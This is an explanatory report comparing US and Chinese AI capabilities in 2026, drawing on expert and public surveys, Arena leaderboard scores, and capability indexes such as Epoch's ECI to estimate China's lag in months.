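# How far ahead of China the United States is in AI, and how anyone can tell

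## The two AI industries and what is being compared

The United States and China are home to almost all the companies that build the most capable general AI models, the systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the leading Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military power. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the American bank JPMorganChase, describes the contest as "fundamentally a two-country race". Who is ahead, and by how much, depends a good deal on what one compares.

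### Training, running and testing a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a huge file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a program that uses them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post from its developer, Moonshot AI.

Training sets those numbers. In pre-training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer improves the result with more specialised material and with practice on tasks, strengthening whatever led to good answers. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took only about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's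 combined compute in early 2024, and a projection that it would take 55% by the end of 2026. A developer can now get a noticeably better model without a new round of pre-training, and Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes every gain over the company's previous model to post-training.

Running a model means putting a request through the finished weights to get an answer. One answer takes far less computing than training, but JPMorganChase notes that serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more resources than building it. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers.

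Training and running AI models both use compute, the amount of calculation available for the job. Compute comes from specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. "High-end chips" here means the AI processors whose sale to China US rules restrict.

Testers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks that test whether a model can find security flaws in software. A score depends on the model, how long it may work, and which "harness" (the surrounding software that lets it open files and run commands) the tester gives it. Moonshot ran many of its K3 tests in its own harness and tested several American models in their makers' harnesses. This is reasonable, but because set-ups vary, two careful testers can get different scores for the same model.

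Results like these can be expressed as a lag in time. If an American model reaches some level of capability in January and a Chinese model reaches it in July, the lag at that level is six months. This is easier to grasp than a difference in points, but nobody can calculate it until the second model arrives, so any statement about today's lag is partly a forecast. The same difference in scores also means a longer lag when progress is slow than when it is fast. The starting date is a choice too, since a company may have had a model for months before releasing it.

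### The developers, and which of them publish their weights

The most visible difference between the two industries is how they release their models. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, former White House technology official R. David Edelman compares a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. He concedes that the comparison is slightly generous, because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data, so outsiders can use and alter the model but could not recreate it from scratch.

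| Developer | Country | Main models | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Not for its leading models |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | No |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Not for its leading models |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V and R series | Yes, including V4 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Yes, including K3 |
| Zhipu | China | GLM | Yes, including GLM-5.3 |
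| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Many models, but not all of the largest |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | Not for its leading models |

Zhipu uses the name Z.ai outside China (TechNode, 2026). Alibaba is an online retail and cloud-computing group, and ByteDance created TikTok. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are specialist AI firms. The division between open and closed models is not strictly national. OpenAI and Google have both published smaller open-weight models, and ByteDance, like the American companies, keeps its best models closed.

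Some open models are also more open than others. DeepSeek released V4 under the standard MIT licence, which lets people do nearly anything with it (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Moonshot wrote its own variant of that licence. The version that came with the earlier Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Even when a model is free to download, running it can be expensive. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more linked AI processors, so those who run it themselves are mostly companies, cloud providers and well-equipped laboratories.

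Open weights help anyone trying to measure the gap. A tester can run an open model privately, as often as needed, and be sure that it has not changed between tests. With a closed model, the tester depends on the company's service.

### Events from 2022 to late 2026

On 7 October 2022, before any of the Chinese models that made headlines, the US Commerce Department announced export controls that limited China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with open weights and a technical report. DeepSeek (2025) presented it as the equal of OpenAI's o1. R1 shocked the United States, where many people had assumed a much wider gap. On 6 November 2025 Moonshot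 released Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model that could use software tools 200 to 300 times in a row, as Willison (2025) reported in *Kimi K2 Thinking*.

Releases came faster in 2026. DeepSeek released a preview of V4, with its weights, on 24 April (DeepSeek, 2026). Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Among the American companies, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*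 (2026). By the end of that month, discussion had shifted from China catching up to China falling back, perhaps to nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

### Four things "ahead" can mean

Most headlines are about who has the best model. Few people dispute that the United States leads on this measure, but they disagree about the size of the lead. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay otherwise respectful of Chinese strengths, gives the United States "the undisputed lead" on models. Moonshot conceded in its launch post for K3 that the model trailed the best closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

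A country can also be ahead in resources: money, chips, skilled people and electricity. The United States has far more capital and compute, while China has the advantage in electricity. The Freedom Frequency essay reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. But Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that spare power cannot become compute without advanced chips and memory, which China is short of. Cheap electricity does make less efficient chips more practical to use, but this benefit is limited.

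Use across the economy is a separate matter, and many people assume that China leads. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, says Chinese policymakers want AI in manufacturing, education, health care, drug discovery and government services all at once. JPMorganChase argues that in the Industrial Revolution, wide adoption of new tools could matter as much as inventing them, or more. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in the American journal of that name, argues against a Chinese lead. After R1 appeared, Chinese hospitals and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek, often on machines with no connection to the software they worked with. Some small hospitals had no system for collecting the data the model needed, and many rural ones still kept patient records on paper. American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese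 ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's.

Those last two figures measure readiness for AI rather than use of it, so they don't settle which country is ahead in everyday use. But they do describe what firms already have in place, whereas much of the case for a Chinese lead consists of government plans. Qian complains about this habit of treating stated ambitions as achievements. For now, the belief that China is well ahead in everyday use seems popular but not well supported.

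The remaining comparison concerns machines that act in the physical world, such as robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Chan expects faster innovation in China here, for two reasons. China has the world's largest supply chain for robot parts, from sensors and batteries to joints and hands. It also has the largest manufacturing sector, so it has more factories where robots can work. Working robots produce data that developers can use to train better ones. None of this requires the best language model, so a country could lead in these machines while trailing in language models.

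People disagree about whether a lead in one area produces a lead in another. JPMorganChase treats the areas as linked, because energy limits how much hardware a country can run and wide use of models yields data for the next ones. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, narrower than most people think, but acknowledges that its scorecard rests on qualitative judgement. Qian thinks the links are mostly weak for the best models. For instance, only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, internet data. The Freedom Frequency essay takes a position between these two, arguing that China would have almost every other advantage if it could solve its shortage of compute, but that it has not done so. Qian's argument seems stronger for the next year or two, since China lacks chips and nothing else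 on the list can replace them. It is much less secure over a decade, in which China might learn to make its own.

### The argument over the word "race"

American officials constantly talk about an AI race with China. On the Brookings podcast, the host plays a clip of Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Chan responds that the idea of a race "flattens everything", because in Chan's view the two countries have different goals. American developers are preoccupied with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can, while Chinese policy aims to put AI to use. Edelman agrees that the word "race" oversimplifies, and suspects that people in Washington often use it to justify policies they wanted for other reasons.

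The contrast in goals is probably too simple. DeepSeek closed its V4 announcement by calling AGI its "ultimate goal", and Chan acknowledges that some Chinese founders talk this way. The contrast may describe the two governments better than the companies. Edelman also grants that people on both sides sincerely see a race, and considers the idea more deeply rooted in China than in the United States.

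The word is most misleading when a result on one of the four counts is taken as a result on all of them. After Kimi K3 launched, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead in the AI race. The main evidence was the model's place in a ranking for front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see on a screen.

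There is still a decent case for keeping the word "race", because for some purposes it matters a great deal who gets there first. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could find software flaws that human experts had missed. Chan dislikes the race metaphor, but he says it would be bad for the United States if China had such a model first and could try it on American defences. JPMorganChase argues more broadly that being first may bring lasting economic and military advantages.

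Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives another reason in an essay that Qian quotes. Amodei wants democracies to be able to slow AI development for the sake of safety, but argues that if they slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. On this view, the size of the lead in months matters directly. Qian doubts that anyone would ever agree to use the lead to slow down. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer.

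## What surveys of experts and the public say about who leads

Surveys have produced conflicting answers about which country is ahead in AI. In most of the countries surveyed, the public names China. Experts are almost evenly split, though their answers were about the coming years rather than today.

### What experts expect in 2026, 2035 and 2036

Three large surveys of experts, all from late 2025 or the first half of 2026, each include a question relevant to the contest between the two countries. In each case, experts were asked for a forecast rather than who leads now.

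The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI systems, the most capable general models at a given date, in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports on 362 responses from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Respondents moved a slider between 0, for two or three actors, and 100, for dozens. On this scale, 46% expected frontier AI to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens.

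Those descriptions simplify the answers. CFR sorted people by the half of the slider they chose, so someone who stopped just past the middle counts as expecting dozens of actors. An "actor" can also be either a company or a state, so someone who expects only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to remain at the top would put the slider in the same place as someone who expects one American giant and one Chinese one, although they have opposite views of China's prospects.

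The result also depends on whom CFR reached. It emailed its own members and a network of partner institutes abroad and did not try to get a representative sample. Among respondents who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. Of those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected frontier AI to stay with a few actors, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group was also the largest. Without it, the overall share would have been about 57%, reversing the headline result.

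The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, came closer to asking who will lead. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) describes its survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries, which ran in November and December 2025. About half were US citizens, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. Asked which country would lead in technological innovation in 2036, 47% named the United States and 44% named China. Technological innovation includes batteries, medicines and aircraft as well as AI. The three-point gap is also very small for a survey of 447 people, since chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about nine points even in a random sample.

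The share of people who name a country has no fixed relation to the size of that country's lead. Aylward and colleagues take the 47 to 44 split as a hint that the two countries could be peers, but the split would have been just as even if half the respondents had expected a very large American lead and the other half a very large Chinese one.

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, polled 766 people in October and November 2025 for its *Annual survey of experts and observers*. 46% expected China to make major progress in AI during 2026, another 33% expected very major progress, and 2% expected minor progress. Expectations were much higher for AI than for the other technologies in the survey. For semiconductors, where China's shortage is worst, 56% expected major or very major progress.

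This result shows strong confidence in China, but it doesn't compare China with any other country. China could make very major progress in a year and still fall further behind if American companies made more. The sample is also less expert than the title suggests, since MERICS invited members of the wider public as well as specialists. About 79% of those who gave a location were in Europe and fewer than 7% were in the United States.

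### What the public and business groups say about today

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults conducted from 22 to 28 June. Asked which country is more advanced in developing AI, 36% chose China, 12% chose the United States, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. China's three-to-one margin therefore comes from the just under half of respondents who chose one country over the other.

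The London consultancy Public First polled more widely, surveying more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. In 11 of those countries, the largest share of respondents put China ahead on AI capability and innovation. The Next Web describes this as a "clear majority" in all 11, but country figures from Futurism show that China fell short of a majority in at least two, with 49% in Mexico and 40% in Canada. Respondents in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States favoured the United States.

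South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* reports that China did worse on trust than on capability in the same poll. This makes it less likely that respondents who put China ahead were just naming the country they preferred.

Business organisations lean the same way. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Pulse 2026* (2026) draws on chambers of commerce in economies that produce 90% of world output. Reuters' *Handelskammern sehen China im KI-Wettbewerb vor den USA* (2026) reports that half of the 352 chambers, from 113 countries, consider China the leader, and that even the North American chambers chose China over the United States by a wide margin. But the chambers were judging the development and use of AI together, so a chamber could believe that American companies have the best models and still name China because it expects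 Chinese factories to use AI more.

| Who answered | What the question covers | United States | China | Equal, other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults (Pew Research Center) | AI development, today | 12% | 36% | 51% |
| Americans (Public First) | AI, today | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Canadians (Public First) | AI, today | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| Mexicans (Public First) | AI, today | 36% | 49% | 15% |
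| All chambers of commerce | AI development and use, today | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| North American chambers | AI development and use, today | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| Atlantic Council's experts | Technological innovation, 2036 | 47% | 44% | 9% |

### Two polls of Americans that contradict each other

Pew and Public First both asked Americans which country is ahead in AI now, and Public First published its results in the same month that Pew carried out its survey. Pew's respondents chose China over the United States by three to one, while Public First's chose the United States by two to one.

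The answers on offer must explain part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. Pew let people say that the two countries were about equal, while Public First's American figures add up to 100% without such an answer. Suppose everyone who told Pew "about equal" had named the United States instead, along with enough of the unsure people to lower their share from 33% to Public First's 25%. The share naming the United States would then rise from 12% to 38%, still far short of 51%, and China's share would still be 12 points higher than in the Public First poll.

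Wording may explain some of the remaining difference. Pew asked who is more "advanced", while Public First asked who is "leading". One word might make people think of ChatGPT and the other of robots and high-speed trains, but this is a guess. The two firms may also have reached different sorts of people. Whatever the reason, two polls of the same country that differ this much are weak evidence about AI itself. They are better evidence that many people have no settled view, and that small changes in the question can change their answers.

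### How Chinese developers rate their own chances

The people who build Chinese models are more cautious about China's standing than the foreign public is. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking the leading American firms within three to five years. Moonshot was similarly modest when it launched Kimi K3.

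These statements deserve more weight than a poll answer. Lin knew from daily work what a top Chinese team could do and what it lacked, and developers don't usually gain customers by playing down their own products. Chinese developers may have a motive for modesty, because alarm in Washington over their progress can lead to tighter export controls, and those that want more support at home have a reason to stress how far behind they are. Still, it is hard to believe that China is clearly ahead in models when a leading Chinese model builder gave long odds against that happening by the end of the decade.

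Lin's figure is the chance of overtaking, though, so it doesn't measure the size of the lead. A company could stay either three months or three years behind for five years and never overtake, so someone who expects either gap could agree with Lin.

### Why the experts divide so evenly

The Atlantic Council's experts barely favoured the United States over China, even though private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of about 23 to 1 (The Next Web, 2026). The surveys support some possible explanations for this much better than others.

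One possible explanation is that people react to the latest impressive release. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times explains Americans' views this way in *Pew survey shows Americans see China as more advanced on AI*. It quotes Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who credits a run of large open-source models and names Kimi K3 as a pivotal force. But Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than two weeks after Pew finished its survey, so K3 cannot have influenced the result.

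Earlier model releases might have changed respondents' opinions. CFR opened its survey six days after DeepSeek released the preview of V4, and Kimi K2 Thinking came out while the Atlantic Council and MERICS were collecting answers. More than 65% of CFR's respondents said a major open-source release at the frontier would lead capabilities to spread to more actors. But none of these results compares similar people's answers to the same question before and after a release, so they don't show whether a release changed opinions.

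Americans already thought highly of Chinese AI years before DeepSeek's R1. In 2019, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reported a survey in which Americans rated each country's AI separately. Ten per cent considered the United States the best in the world and 7% considered China the best, while 36% rated the United States above average and 45% gave China that rating. The two ratings combined put China slightly ahead, with 52% against 46%. Pew used a different scale, so the figures can't show how much opinion has moved since.

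People who are uncertain don't always choose a safe answer in the middle, as CFR's slider shows on a related question. Its respondents admitted to considerable doubt about their forecasts, yet only 10% of them placed the slider between 40 and 60 when they predicted how widely frontier AI would spread. Most chose a position well towards one end or the other, and the overall result was nearly even because the two opposed camps were about the same size.

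In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects models to keep improving as developers add data, computing power and size, which would keep frontier AI too expensive for all but a few. The other camp expects new methods or chips to make it cheap. This is an interpretation of the pattern, and CFR didn't ask about it directly. The difference matters for China because a country with less money and fewer high-end chips has much better prospects if frontier AI becomes cheap.

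The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts who make repeated predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and about half from disagreement among experts. Either can produce a middling average, so the Atlantic Council's percentages alone don't show whether its 447 respondents were hesitant or split into two confident camps.

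The Atlantic Council's results don't fit especially well with the idea that people judge models and ignore budgets. Anyone who looked only at test scores might call the contest close, since The Next Web puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. But the Atlantic Council's respondents expected the United States to be the leading military power in 2036 by a wide margin and China to be the leading economic power, by 58% to 33%. They seem to have been weighing whole countries, with technology somewhere between military and economic power. At least some experts do consider budgets. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, two economics specialists at the Atlantic Council, cite the flow of AI investment to the United States as a reason to doubt that China will overtake the American economy by 2036.

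The explanation works even less well for the public. An American model leads on most comparisons, so people who judged by models should name the United States. Global Times also reports that 36% of chatbot users in Pew's poll considered China more advanced, the same share as among non-users. The two shares would probably differ if experience with the models mattered much. Liu's other suggestion, that people judge by videos they have seen of Chinese AI at work in factories and cities, seems better.

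The remaining explanation is that the answer scales are too coarse to measure the size of the lead, which is clear from the questions themselves. If one group of experts all believed the United States was two months ahead, and another group all believed it was three years ahead, both groups would unanimously answer "the United States" when asked which country leads. Surveying more people would not reveal the difference.

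CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* asks respondents for the most likely state of frontier AI in 2035. They can choose a duopoly of the United States and China, with or without near rivals; a world with five or more leading actors; American dominance, in which China "falls significantly behind"; or the reverse. There is no option for a modest American lead. Someone who expects China to trail by six months would presumably have to pick the duopoly, as would someone who expects China to draw level or edge in front.

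Because the scales are coarse, we can learn little about the size of the gap from an even split. But coarse scales don't make experts favour China, so they can't explain why 44% of the Atlantic Council's respondents did. A better survey would ask respondents to estimate how many months after an American model a Chinese one will reach a particular capability, and to give a range that reflects their uncertainty.

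### The limits of expert judgement

Even a well-designed survey depends on what the experts know. Most respondents to CFR's survey specialized in fields other than AI. The largest group, 28%, worked in international relations or security, while 17% did AI or computer science research. Only 39% rated their familiarity with the technical side of AI at four or five out of five, compared with 73% for international relations. That mix suits questions about treaties, but a question about whether training costs will fall calls for a group with more technical expertise than expertise in international relations.

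Experts can also keep repeating a consensus after the facts have changed. Lipsky and Yin make this complaint about the Atlantic Council's own respondents, most of whom expected China to have the world's top economy by 2036. They point out that before 2020 this was the conventional view, and Bloomberg Economics expected China to pass the United States in the early 2030s. In 2023 Bloomberg moved the date to the mid-2040s. Lipsky and Yin calculate that at 2025 growth rates, China would pass the United States in 2041. If strategists are several years out of date on economic growth, even though governments publish figures every quarter, they could easily be out of date on AI models too, since those change every few weeks.

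Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of claims by the heads of AI companies that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is imminent. The company heads have seen models that outsiders have not, but they also have investors to persuade and, in the American case, a government to convince that China is close behind. The panel has less at stake but also less information. Neither group's opinion can replace directly comparing the capabilities of the two countries' models.

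## What public leaderboards, capability indexes and user choices show

The best-known direct comparison of AI models comes from Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for the better answer. By 21 August 2026, Arena's general text ranking drew on more than 7.9 million votes and covered 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

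### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too good. Arena's *FAQ* describes the solution, a statistical method called Bradley-Terry that closely resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model gets a score, and the difference between two scores gives the expected result when they meet:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

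The calculation finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes. A model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of them, and a model 400 points ahead about 91%.

People tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so a developer could gain votes just by adding bullet points. To correct for this, Arena includes differences in length, headings, bold text and lists in its calculation and estimates their effect on votes separately from each model's score.

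The result still measures what people like. Someone who asks a medical question often can't tell whether the more convincing answer is correct, and many everyday requests are too easy to show which of two very good models is better. Arena added a separate score for factual accuracy in 2026, but most headlines still use the main ranking.

*AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the rankings for 23 to 29 November by the Chinese technology site IT之家, shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the text list with 1,527 points. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488. Each score has a margin of error that shrinks as votes come in. It was about 10 points for Carbon, which had 4,255 votes, and 4 points for K3, which had 45,111.

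### Why a lead of 2.7% means little

Published percentages make the American lead sound tiny. Stanford University's annual report, the AI Index 2026, put it at 2.7% in March, the same figure The Next Web gave. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, and reports in October put it at about 3%.

On an Arena score near 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points. The formula then gives the leading model an expected 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.1)), or about 56%, of the votes. Users would still pick the other model in about 44 of every 100 votes.

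The percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every model without changing any prediction. A model with 1,540 points leads one with 1,500 by 2.7%. After the subtraction, they would have 540 and 500 points, and the lead would be 8%, even though the models and votes were the same. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is also arbitrary.

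Percentages from different scales are not comparable. In June, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged about 17% higher than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 across benchmarks. That is more than six times Stanford's figure from three months earlier, but most of the difference could come from the choice of scale.

A small gap in points can also mean a long lag in time. In late November, Kimi K3, the highest-scoring Chinese model on the text list, had still not matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released almost ten months earlier, on 5 February 2026. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Kimi K3 had 15 fewer, a difference well outside the margins of error.

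On Arena's list for front-end coding, the gap was larger in points than on the text list but much shorter in months. The top American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 1,822 and the top Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, scored 1,752, a gap of 70 points. But Qwen4 Max was within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September.

I would not take the ten months literally, though.

 

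Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502 points on the text list, level with the much older Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's models improved a great deal between the two releases by most other measures. Some kinds of progress barely affect scores on this list, probably because few visitors ask for anything hard enough to reveal them.

### How the two main indexes combine benchmarks

A capability index combines many benchmark results into one number, without using votes. The most widely quoted is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In August it combined nine tests of economically useful tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The firm chooses the tests and how much each one counts, and the score falls between 0 and 100.

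The choice of weights matters a lot. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index in July. Scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability, which seems fair.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lets the data set the weights. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method gives each benchmark two properties. Difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is:

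score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark that every strong model passes has little influence on how those models rank. The scale's starting point is arbitrary here too, and Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

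The method's weakness is that it assumes one underlying ability. A model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at mathematics gets a single score in between, which may not describe its ability at either. Scores also change as results come in. Scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's ECI at 155.5 from its first few results, and Epoch later arrived at 157.3. The difference equals about a month and a half of progress at the usual pace.

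### How many months behind the indexes put China

Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months over that period. The lag stayed between four and 14 months.

A newer set of scores from Epoch AI, dated 1 September 2026, makes it possible to extend the comparison. Kimi K3, launched on 16 July, scored 157.3, which puts it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). K3 had therefore passed the best American model of early February but not the best of early March, which puts it between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The same calculation for other well-known Chinese models gives these lags:

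| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

These ranges exist only because American record scores rise in steps. They leave out the considerable uncertainty in the scores themselves. Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so K3's lag could be between about three months and almost eight.

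The Artificial Analysis index gives much shorter lags than the ECI. Scaling01 used it to put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. For GLM-5.2, Hindustan Times found a comparable Western model from about four months earlier, while the ECI puts the lag at seven or eight months. The indexes also differ on whether China is catching up. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

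Much of this disagreement comes from what Chinese developers are good at. Coding and agent tasks dominate the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The tests Moonshot chose were more flattering to K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published. But scaling01 points out that 24 of them tested vision or agent tasks and that none tested cybersecurity or serious mathematics.

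Some of the disagreement may come from developers training their models to do well on particular tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, with private ones. Chinese models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, Hindustan Times reports. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be training their models for the public tests without meaning to.

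Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *GLM-5.3* that a high place on the Artificial Analysis index directly affects Zhipu's share price, which gives the company a reason to care about test scores. But Lambert says that many companies, not just Chinese ones, buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, and doubts that Zhipu has done enough of this to spoil its model. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is more likely to be narrower than its American rivals, because it handles only text and Zhipu can concentrate on a few valuable uses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, treating an open model's benchmark results as an upper limit on its quality. Even so, Mowshowitz put GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it similar to a model from six months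 earlier.

The ECI's longer lags seem more accurate for general ability, since the index covers more kinds of work and the private tests give similar results. The shorter lags may be more relevant to a company that only wants help writing software.

All these figures are based on when an American model first did what a Chinese model can do now. Scaling01 also estimated how long China would take to match the best American model of the time, Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026. The central estimates ranged from about eight and a half to 11 months after Mythos appeared, roughly twice the lag measured for K3. These estimates are much less certain than the measured lags because they depend on trends continuing.

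How many months a gap in points represents also depends on how fast models are improving. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones since January by an average of eight ECI points, or four months. The highest score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of eight points would take almost seven months. But American models gained more than 11 points between early October 2025 and late April 2026, so eight points took them less time than usual.

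### Why China seemed to catch up in summer and fall back by November

In late April the best American model on the ECI was almost 11 points ahead of the best Chinese one. When K3 came out in mid-July, the gap was about five points. Chinese developers had gained more than six points in three months, while American progress had stalled. The top American score rose by less than one point between late April and mid-August, compared with about four at the usual pace.

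The US government contributed to the impression of a stall. On 12 June the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), which also mentions a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some of the strongest American models were hard or impossible to get for a few weeks.

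The two countries looked closest in August. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60, against 63 and 61 for the American models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On Arena's web development list, K3 was second with 1,674 points, 17 behind Opus 5.

By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Ahmed reports a score of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer version of K3. The gap appears to have grown from three points to 18.

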